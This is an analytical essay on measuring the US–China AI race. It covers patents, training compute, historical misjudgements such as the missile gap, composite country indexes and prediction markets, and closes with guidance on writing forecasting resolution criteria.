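| AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| AI papers with a known country, 2024 | 12.0% | 29.2% |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Among the 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |

The citation figures probably exaggerate the American lead in patents. Older patents have had longer to collect citations, and most of China's are recent, since its share of grants was below 20% in 2015. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country. Citation habits differ between countries too, so an American patent may collect more citations than an equally useful Chinese one.

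Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues instead find that Chinese AI inventors cite American patents more intensively than American inventors cite Chinese ones, and conclude that China still depends on American research. Both could be right if Stanford HAI's finding reflects raw totals and Fang and colleagues' adjusts for how many patents there are to cite, because China has many more patents from recent years. Otherwise the findings contradict each other, and neither is firm enough to support a claim about which country learns more from the other.

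Fang and colleagues measured how much a company's share price rose on the day it received a patent, after allowing for movements in the whole market. In both China and the United States, AI patents raised share prices by more than other patents did. This is good evidence that many Chinese AI patents have commercial value, despite sceptics' claims that subsidies and official targets have filled China's total with worthless patents. The study compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents, not with American AI patents.

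But even a valuable patent may have little to do with the most capable models. IBM and Microsoft rank first and second in American AI patents in almost every field, yet neither is among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists as the main producers of notable models in 2025. The electricity company State Grid, one of China's largest holders of AI patents in some fields, isn't on the list either.

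## Cases where a proxy misjudged real capability

Money, chips and factories can mislead in the same way as patents. In 2025, AI models from DeepSeek and OpenAI performed much better than expected from their training compute. Decades earlier, American officials and industry leaders overestimated the Soviet Union and then Japan by judging each country on what it could build or was willing to spend.

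### DeepSeek V3 and R1

At the end of 2024, Chinese AI was far behind American AI on the usual input measures. American AI companies had raised about 12 times as much private investment that year as Chinese ones, and the US government had restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released on 26 December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a cut-down chip that Nvidia made for Chinese customers. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took more than ten times as many. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from V3. OpenAI's o1 may have taken ten times as many operations as R1, though Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls its figure for o1 a guess.

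The gap in capability was far smaller. V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B on the ECI, and R1 came close to o1. Outsiders could check this quickly because DeepSeek published both models' weights. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that open-weight models, previously much further behind, were level with the best models of six months earlier. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put R1 level with the best models of September 2024, four months before R1's release, and only marginally ahead of V3. Most of METR's tasks are private, so contamination probably does not explain these results.

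R1 looked closer to the frontier on other tests. In May 2025 it scored 60 to o1's 62 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025). In DeepSeek's comparison, o1 scored higher than R1 on six of 11 benchmarks. METR's tasks require a model to work on its own through many steps, which may be why METR found a longer lag.

Epoch AI later lowered its score for V3. Its data from late 2025 gave V3 136.5 on the ECI, but that score also covered an improved version from March 2025. When Epoch AI separated the two in 2026, the original fell to 133.0. This increased V3's lag from nine days to three and a half months, because the first American model to match it was now o1-preview rather than o1. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* now gives the model 132, one point below the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. R1's score has hardly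 changed, from 139.3 in 2025 to 139 in the latest scoring, against 141 for o1.

**DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost.** DeepSeek's low reported cost led to the opposite mistake. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by one chip), almost all of it for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

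*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of that of MiniMax, another Chinese company. If V3's run was a similar share of DeepSeek's spending, the company spent between $25 million and $58 million on compute to develop it. This range is rough because the shares cover all the models that each company released in about a year.

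The added cost of R1 is less certain. Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million in January 2025. In September, CTV News reported, DeepSeek published a figure of $294,000, which covers only the training it added to V3. CTV News also reported that investors around the world sold technology shares in January because they thought cheap Chinese models threatened companies such as Nvidia. Many people were comparing the cost of one training run with American companies' entire budgets. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost only tens of millions of dollars to train, while Anthropic was raising billions for everything else. It also noted that GPT-4o, the model most often compared with V3, was already seven months old.

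V3's cost was low but not mysterious. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict the cost from the model's size and training data, and got about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token (37 billion out of 671 billion). Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

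6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek's V3 uses only about one-eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI attributes V3's lead over Llama to design improvements like this one and perhaps to better data. The compute count didn't measure how efficiently DeepSeek used its compute, so it made the gap in capability look too wide.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

Training compute can also mislead when comparing two American companies. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-5, released four weeks later, at about 6.6 × 10^25. Grok 4 therefore seems to have had 7.6 times as much compute, but it scores 147.4 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Grok 4 was top of Artificial Analysis's index when it came out, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, so the compute ranking looked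 right until people could test GPT-5.

Epoch AI labels both compute figures "speculative", its least certain grade. It estimated Grok 4's training compute from what was known about the training of Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. The result was 246 million hours on H100 chips, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

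Estimates like these can be wrong by a factor of two or three. For Claude Opus 4, another speculative case, Epoch AI gives a central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and a range that starts at a third of that. If Epoch overestimated Grok 4's compute by a factor of two and underestimated GPT-5's by the same factor, Grok 4 would still have used nearly twice as much. If both errors were a factor of three, GPT-5 would have used slightly more. So Grok 4 probably used more compute, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that OpenAI was 7.6 times as efficient.

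GPT-5 was probably a better model than Grok 4, but the difference in their scores is small. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, Grok 4's 90% interval runs from 144.7 to 153.7 and GPT-5's from 147.3 to 156.3.

GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence that compute can rank models wrongly. OpenAI released it in February 2025 after training it with about 3.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly six times the estimate for GPT-5. Yet it scores about 137, which is about 13 points below GPT-5 and much too large a gap to be measurement error.

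Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how a developer could match a model's performance with less training compute. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. From September 2024, new ways of training models to reason made post-training much more valuable. Epoch roughly estimates that $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

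The figures also cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. A ranking by final runs leaves out both the new method and the experiments that made it work.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In December, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use by mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought it could have 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

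In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, down from 50 to 100 three months earlier. Even the lower estimate was too high, because the Soviet Union's only operational base, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, had four launch pads. The United States had dozens of ICBMs by then, so it was ahead.

Satellite photographs settled whether the missing missiles existed. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before the flights over it stopped in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down. In August 1960 the Corona programme recovered its first satellite film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By the summer of 1961 analysts had examined most of the places where the missiles could have been and hadn't found them.

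The agencies had based their forecasts on how many missiles Soviet industry could build, and people came to treat them as forecasts of how many it would build. The first Soviet ICBM needed a huge launch pad and took hours to prepare, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

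American interests also pushed the estimates up. The US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force, several times those of the Army and Navy. The services had access to much the same evidence but disagreed about what the Soviet Union intended, which no one could infer from factory capacity.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason, understand speech and translate between languages. Japan had recently overtaken American companies in memory chips, so many people expected it to succeed again. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead in computing. American companies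 set up a research consortium, the Pentagon began a programme it expected to cost $1 billion, and Britain started its own national programme.

The project did build working computers. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them, and designed machines for it. The machines had hundreds of processors working at once and reached the lower end of the original speed target. But they couldn't hold a conversation or translate well, and almost nobody outside the project used them. MITI offered the software free to anyone in 1992. The project's clearest lasting benefit was probably the researchers it trained.

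People discovered the mistake gradually, as ordinary computers improved. By the late 1980s, general-purpose processors were getting faster so quickly that specialized AI machines made little commercial sense. Most of the AI systems that later succeeded learn from large amounts of data, an approach the project had not chosen.

The budget for Japan's Fifth Generation computer project showed how hard the country was trying, but not whether it had chosen the right approach. MITI, the trade ministry, spent only a little over 50 billion yen over the decade, roughly $300 million to $450 million depending on the exchange rate, while IBM alone spent billions of dollars on research and development every year. Alarm about the project came mostly from Japan's earlier successes in cars and chips, where its companies were improving products that already existed.

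### Inputs over longer periods

These cases don't rule out that inputs predict capability well in the long run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that compute does, since it matters most in deciding which companies can compete at the frontier, and greater efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth as much. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

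The essay considers whether companies with less compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. It argues that they are unlikely to out-invent the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Copying is faster. For example, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But the leaders can copy too, and they keep improving while a follower trains its next model.

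Distillation helps followers most, because the leaders have no better model to learn from. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics exam, compared with 79.8% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. The essay's guess, based on limited evidence, is that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one.

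Epoch's own data support part of this argument. Compute ranks models well when the same developer trains them at about the same time. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and their ECI scores in Epoch AI's data rise with compute:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 115.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 125.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.8 |

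Compute is a much worse guide when the models come from different years. These five models all used roughly the same amount, according to Epoch AI:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24 (speculative) | 119.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.0 |
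| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.6 |

In 29 months, better methods and data added 27 points without a large increase in compute. This is more than twice the gain from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 30 times as much compute. Compute is therefore a poor guide to a model's ability unless one also knows when the model was trained.

Combining the two tables gives a rough estimate of how many months of progress a compute advantage provides. Between the Llama 3.1 models, ten times as much compute would have added about 12 points at the lower end of their compute range and 4 at the upper end. The frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year, so a tenfold advantage provides roughly three to ten months of progress, which is consistent with China's average lag of seven months.

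The match may be partly luck. The score for the smallest Llama model is very uncertain, and the exchange rate may differ for reasoning models. The frontier's yearly gain also includes the effect of extra compute, so the calculation doesn't fully separate compute from methods. But the calculation explains how a country can have far less compute and still be only months behind, and it suggests that such a gap doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

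The strongest evidence for the essay's claim is that the United States has stayed ahead of China. It has had much more compute throughout, and every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American. Chinese models have reached the same scores with less compute, but later. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train and scored within half a point of GPT-5, eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out. If the speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, DeepSeek V4 Pro used about a seventh as much.

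The essay suggests that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has, but if neither gap changed much, the data can't show that one caused the other. A steady lag could also come from the time followers take to copy new methods. The essay also had to rely on final training runs because it lacked enough data on companies' total compute.

### How long inputs mislead

Training compute is most misleading just after somebody finds a better method. In early 2025, GPT-4.5 had used about 100 times as much compute as R1 but scored about two points lower, because R1 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 wasn't. Epoch AI expected the distortion to be temporary, because companies were increasing the compute for the new kind of post-training so quickly that it would soon rival pre-training, and they couldn't keep up that pace for much more than a year. After that, better models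 would again need more compute overall. Epoch's mid-2026 data have no compute estimates for the American models that led the ECI that year, so they can't be used to check whether this happened.

The United States had more compute and stayed ahead even while the new method was spreading. R1 narrowed its lead to between one and four months, depending on how one counts, but the lead then widened again. A large national advantage in compute has therefore been a good guide to which country leads in AI models from year to year, but a poor guide to how far ahead it is at any given moment.

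The older mistakes lasted longer because real capability took longer to observe. Testers could run DeepSeek's models within days of their release, but analysts needed about three years and a new kind of satellite to count Soviet missiles. Japan's project had ten years to produce results, and for much of that time many foreign observers kept treating its budget and ambitions as evidence of progress.

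A large change in China's access to compute would be a better test of whether inputs predict capability than its steady lag so far. If compute matters as much as Epoch AI thinks, the American rule on rented chips that took effect in November 2026 should lengthen that lag, although the effect may take a year or more to show up in new models. In April the essay already described the lag as unlikely to shrink much within two or three years. If Chinese companies lose much of their rented compute and the lag doesn't grow, the case that compute predicts capability will be much weaker.

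## How rankings and forecasting questions have defined the leader

Compute is a better guide to which country is ahead than to how far ahead it is, and every other measure also has gaps. Several organisations therefore combine many measures into one score per country. Forecasting sites usually settle a question with one number on one date instead. Both approaches require someone to decide in advance what counts as leading.

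### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford HAI publishes a ranking of countries alongside its AI Index. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. It measures vibrancy in 36 countries using 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars.

The tool first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100, so that it can add dollars to patents. A country with the value x gets

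100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest values are those of all the countries that year. In 2023 the United States had $67.2 billion of private AI investment and China $7.8 billion. If the lowest country had almost none, the United States scored 100 and China about 12. The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars.

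Four senior members of the AI Index team chose the weights. Each gave every pillar and indicator a number from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. Research and development got 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6 and policy 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion got 2 each, and diversity got 1. The team lowered some weights because the data were poor, so a low weight doesn't always mean that the team thought a pillar unimportant. It considered education important, for example, but the figures favour countries that teach in English. It lowered the weight for infrastructure because it had no data on data centres.

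Multiplying an indicator's weight within its pillar by the pillar's own weight gives its share of the total score.

| Indicator | Share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Exports of semiconductor parts | 4.6% |
| Computing speed of listed supercomputers | 4.6% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable AI models produced | 3.7% |
| Private AI investment | 3.6% |

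A country's internet speed counts for slightly more in the ranking than the number of notable models it produces. Having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, counts for more than either. None of the 42 indicators measures how well models perform on tests, so a country could build the best model in the world and barely raise its score until it had built several models.

The tool takes its supercomputer data from the TOP500 list, which supplies 8.8% of the total score, so China's score partly reflects its decision to stop submitting machines. Roughly another tenth of the score comes from LinkedIn data, and LinkedIn closed its Chinese service in 2023. Where a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool uses the median of all the countries, which could be badly wrong for a country with a very large AI industry.

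These weights are from the 2024 edition. For the next edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) added data for 2024 and streamlined the indicators. The United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. A year earlier, the United States had scored 70.06 and China 40.17.

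The gap between the two countries grew from 30 points to 42, while Stanford HAI's own annual report described a shrinking gap between their best models. The change in indicators may explain part of this. The formula can also lower a growing country's score if another country grows faster. China's private AI investment rose by about 60% between 2023 and 2025, from $7.8 billion to $12.4 billion, but American investment more than quadrupled. On that indicator, China's score would have dropped from about 12 to about 4.

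The index also mixes totals with rates, which helps small countries. In the 2023 data Luxembourg scored 26.25 on economic competitiveness, less than a point behind China, because it did well on measures such as the share of its workers with AI skills. When the tool divides everything by population, Luxembourg comes first and the United States third.

### The Global AI Index

The British news company Tortoise Media started the Global AI Index and now publishes it with *The Observer*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place* describes the index's 108 indicators from 24 sources, grouped under implementation, innovation and investment. The 2025 edition ranked the United States first and China second, followed by Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea and France, according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*.

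The IP Wave's *Global AI Index in a Glance* gives the weights for 2023:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Research | 26% |
| Commercial activity | 24% |
| Talent | 15% |
| Development | 14% |
| Infrastructure | 11% |
| Operating environment | 6% |
| Government strategy | 4% |

Tortoise gives government strategy much less weight than the 11% that Stanford's tool gives policy. Both reduce the weight of indicators with incomplete data.

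The index combines scale, meaning a country's total capacity, with intensity, its capacity relative to its population and economy. Including intensity helps Singapore, with about six million people, rank third in the world. It counts against China, which has large totals but 1.4 billion people. Someone asking which country could build the most powerful AI system would care only about scale.

The index always gives the leading country a score of 100. China's score fell from 62 in 2023 to 54 in 2024 (Coughlin, 2025, for the 2024 score). But Security Informed reports that the 2024 edition added new indicators and grew from 62 countries to 83, so the fall might be due more to the changes in method than to anything that happened in China. In *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Puerta Pereira (2025) criticises the index for including many indicators that aren't specific to AI and for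 not letting users change the weights.

### Rhodium Group's index

Rhodium Group's 2026 index converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4. Rhodium averages the scores of individual products, then those of larger groups of products, to get a result for each of eight layers of the technology that AI needs. The index compares China with a bloc that Rhodium calls the G7+.

| Layer | Rhodium's verdict |
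|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant |
| Energy | China leads |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | Parity |
| Connectivity, such as mobile networks | G7+ slight edge |
| Connected devices, such as phones and robots | China dominant |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant |

The bloc contains the G7 countries, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. Grouping them suits Rhodium's purpose of showing what the United States and its partners could do together, but it makes the index a poor guide to American strength alone. In high-bandwidth memory, for example, the bloc has essentially the whole market, but two South Korean companies supply about 85% of it and the American company Micron about 15%.

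Rhodium rates the United States and China at parity in AI models, even though it reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to 14 months. This layer of its ranking also covers adoption, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 31% for American models. China's lead in downloads seems to have offset its lag in capability, but the parity rating alone does not show either gap.

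China has a comfortable lead in energy for AI if the measure is electricity, but not if it is the computing that electricity can power. Rhodium expects China to have enough electricity by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the projected American capacity. But Huawei's servers use about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computation, so the electricity would support only as much computing as 110 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment.

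### How a small change in weights reverses the order

Three figures from Stanford HAI's reporting are enough to build a miniature index. To put them on a common scale, divide each by the larger country's value:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Best model's Arena rating, March 2026 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
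| Average | 0.71 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the United States leads by 0.71 to 0.67. If the weight of robots rises from 33% to 36% and the other two measures get 32% each, the American score becomes 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.12, or about 0.68, and the Chinese score becomes about 0.69. China then leads, although nothing has changed in either country. It would be hard to argue that 33% reflects the true importance of robots better than 36% does.

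The choice of measures affects which country leads even more than the weights do. Leaving out robots puts the United States ahead by 1.00 to 0.51, while leaving out investment puts China ahead by 0.99 to 0.56.

The Arena rating is the only one of the three indicators that measures what AI models can do, and it has almost no effect on the result. It has a third of the weight, but the two countries' scaled values differ by only 0.03, so it adds about 0.01 to the American lead.

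If only two countries are compared, Stanford's formula gives the higher one 100 and the lower one 0 on each measure, so a 2.7% lead on Arena would count as much as a 23-fold lead in investment. The United States would win by 67 to 33. Including more countries reduces this effect, but the margin between two countries then depends on how low the weakest country in the group scores.

An average also lets strength in one measure make up for weakness in another. If private investment in Chinese AI fell to zero, China's average would drop only from 0.67 to 0.66, because its robots and its Arena rating would still hold it up. But a country that couldn't pay for any AI development would probably soon have no competitive models, however many robots it installed.

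One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the three values and takes the cube root, so a country with no investment would score zero. The United Nations adopted this approach for its Human Development Index in 2010, partly so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. On the figures above, the United States leads China by 0.49 to 0.35, and China would overtake it only if the weight on robots passed 42%.

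The geometric mean is much more sensitive than the ordinary average to errors in low values, and China's investment figure is both low and uncertain. Adding government guidance funds, at their average for 2015–2023, raises China's investment from $12.4 billion to $32.9 billion. The geometric mean then gives the United States 0.49 and China 0.48, nearly a tie. Under the ordinary average, the same change narrows the American lead to 0.71 against 0.70. The disputed estimate of state funding therefore affects the result as much as the weights do.

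### How far the rankings agree

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five well-known rankings, including Stanford's and Tortoise's. The average correlation between them was 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Adding two rankings of AI governance lowered the average to 0.33. China's position varied by 31 places across the seven rankings, compared with four for the United States and 61 for India.

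Stanford's and Tortoise's results had a correlation of 0.88. This isn't strong evidence that either is right, because both count research papers, software projects and private investment, and shared errors would also make them agree. The rankings that disagree with them often measure something different. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The International Monetary Fund ranks how well economies could adapt to AI, and its indicators include the reliability of the post and the number of fixed telephone lines.

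Different aims don't fully explain why the indexes disagree. When Levy Yeyati compared only the parts of six indexes that cover innovation and research, the average correlation was still just 0.58.

A ranking built around the physical economy can reverse the usual order. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* ranks countries by the strength of the AI economy they are building, including factories, ports and power systems. It puts China first with 96.0 points and South Korea second with 94.2. Sweden, Singapore, Finland, Germany, Japan and Taiwan come next, so the United States isn't among the first eight. The index is part of an opinion article and deserves less confidence than one with a published method. Still, its focus is close to Ding's theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it.

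Levy Yeyati also warns that governments "invest for the index". A government can publish an AI strategy much faster than it can train engineers or build data centres. In the 2024 edition of Stanford's tool, such a strategy counted for more than 4% of the total score.

### Markets on the best model

Prediction markets use a single measure, so they don't need weights. People buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Polymarket, one of the largest, has repeatedly offered contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month. In 2025 its rules defined the best model as the one with the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at a set hour on the last day.

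The question is about companies, but it also gives a forecast about countries, because the prices of Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies add up to the probability that a Chinese model will rank first. The market does not measure the size of the lead.

In August 2025, the result of Polymarket's market on the leading AI company depended on whether Arena's ratings were adjusted for style. The adjustment reduces the advantage of long and heavily formatted answers. By then Arena showed the adjusted ratings by default, but Polymarket's rules for August specified the unadjusted ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, the model immediately took first place on the default list, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed ahead on the unadjusted one. Traders, who had favoured OpenAI, quickly switched to Google, which won the market. Both companies are American, so the setting did not affect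 which country led, but it would have if one of them had been Chinese.

Rules for breaking ties can be just as arbitrary. Polymarket's rules favored the company whose name came first in the alphabet, so in a tie DeepSeek would have beaten Google and OpenAI but lost to Anthropic. Such a tie is plausible, since Lynch reports that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025.

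In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation entered Arena in second place. The version people could download came 32nd when Arena later added it. If the experimental model had scored a little higher, a prediction market could have paid out on a model that Meta never released.

### When the measure changes or disappears

The source used to settle a forecasting question may also be discontinued before the question closes. Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open-weight models, in March 2025, and anyone who had tied a long-term question to it needed a substitute. Puerta Pereira notes that the European Commission's AI Watch index has published no data since 2021. Sources that continue may change their methods, as Stanford and Tortoise have both done. A bet that China's Vibrancy score would rise between the 2024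 and 2025 editions would have lost, possibly because the indicators were revised.

Sources also disagree on whether China has already taken the lead. Lynch says American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of the performance rankings several times since early 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American. A forecasting question on whether a Chinese model would lead at any time in 2025 could therefore have resolved to yes or no depending on the ranking it used, even with no dispute about the facts.

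The same problem affects forecasts that specify a capability rather than a ranking. In the summer of 2026, Rhodium Group predicted that China would have "Mythos-level capability within months", meaning it would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos. By September, Z.ai's newest model appeared to have fulfilled the forecast if the test is building working cyberattacks. The forecast was still open on general ability then, because Kimi K3 scored below scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview on the Epoch index.

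China's government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027, a target that would be even harder to judge. Rhodium calls the targets vague and difficult to quantify. Counting every firm that has a chatbot would give a very different figure from counting only firms that use AI in most of their work.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, the most detailed public forecast of the AI contest between the United States and China. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI begins to automate its own development and a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is ahead of a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent.

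In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, from smuggled chips, older imports and domestic production, and the best Chinese models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. Both figures are close to real-world estimates. ChinaTalk's count of China's chips comes to 9% of the world's compute without those rented abroad and 14% with them, and the average lag on the Epoch index was 6.3 months from January to August 2026.

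Both forecasts predicted little change, however, because China's usual lag and its share of known AI supercomputers were already close to those figures. Assuming no change would have been almost as accurate.

The scenario's bolder claims about mid-2026 have been less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies into a DeepCent-led collective that soon controls almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a secure zone beside a nuclear power station. Public evidence shows nothing like this. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai still release competing models, and more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count was in rented data centres abroad. Huawei's Horinger campus, one of the largest Chinese sites analysts have found, has less than 5% of the compute inside China. A secret project could escape notice, but one that took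 most new chips should have left the companies visibly short of them.

The scenario's main test is still to come. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and by the autumn DeepCent is only about two months behind. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore expected theft to shrink the lag, even though China still had much less compute. A two-month lag in late 2027 would match their number, but it would support their reasoning only if China had narrowed the gap by stealing a model, because distillation or better training methods could produce the same lag.

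## Writing resolution criteria when the measures disagree

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios wrote that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. If a forecasting site had asked in January whether China would be ahead of the United States in AI at the end of July, the answer would have depended on the rule for settling the question. The table shows the answer under eight possible rules.

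| China is ahead if it has... | United States | China | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top model for front-end coding on Arena | 1,631 | 1,679 | Yes |
| The top model on Artificial Analysis's index | First and second | Third | No |
| The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 160 | 155.5 | No |
| The top score on the government cybersecurity test | 76% | 32% | No |
| The most AI compute in H100-equivalents, delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | No |
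| The most private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | No |
| The fastest machine on the TOP500 list, June 2026 | 1.809 exaflops | 2.198 exaflops | Yes |
| The most AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | Yes |

China is ahead under three rules and behind under five, and both answers are consistent with accurate facts. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) can support either one, because it also reports the $285.9 billion of American private investment.

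Small changes to a resolution rule can change which country leads on a measure. China's Kimi K3 led Arena's front-end ranking but only tied with the American GPT-5.6 Sol on the text ranking. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, showed Kimi K3 just entering the overall top ten. China had the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, but a rule adding up each country's machines would probably have favoured the United States.

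The rows also cover different periods. The newest patent figures were for 2024, so a forecaster asked about July 2026 would partly have been predicting what had already happened. The compute shares weren't public in July; Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported them in *The Epoch Brief* in November.

### Eight steps from a claim to a question

A question writer can prevent most of these disputes by settling eight points before anyone makes a forecast.

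| Step | Bad wording | Good wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision | "Who is winning the AI race?" | "This forecast will help a government decide in spring 2028 whether to keep its chip controls." |
| Choose a measure that fits it | "China leads on major benchmarks." | "The best Chinese model's lag behind American models, in months, on the ECI." |
| Fix the source, version and dates | "According to Arena at the end of 2027." | "According to Arena's text ranking, on its default settings, at 12:00 UTC on 31 January 2028, counting only models released by 31 December 2027." |
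| Assign things to countries | "A Chinese model." | "A model whose developer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China on the release date." |
| Say whether unreleased models count | "The best American model." | "The best American model that any paying customer could use by 31 December 2027." |
| Set a margin | "China leads if its best model scores higher." | "China leads if Epoch AI gives its best model at least a 90% probability of being more capable than the best American one." |
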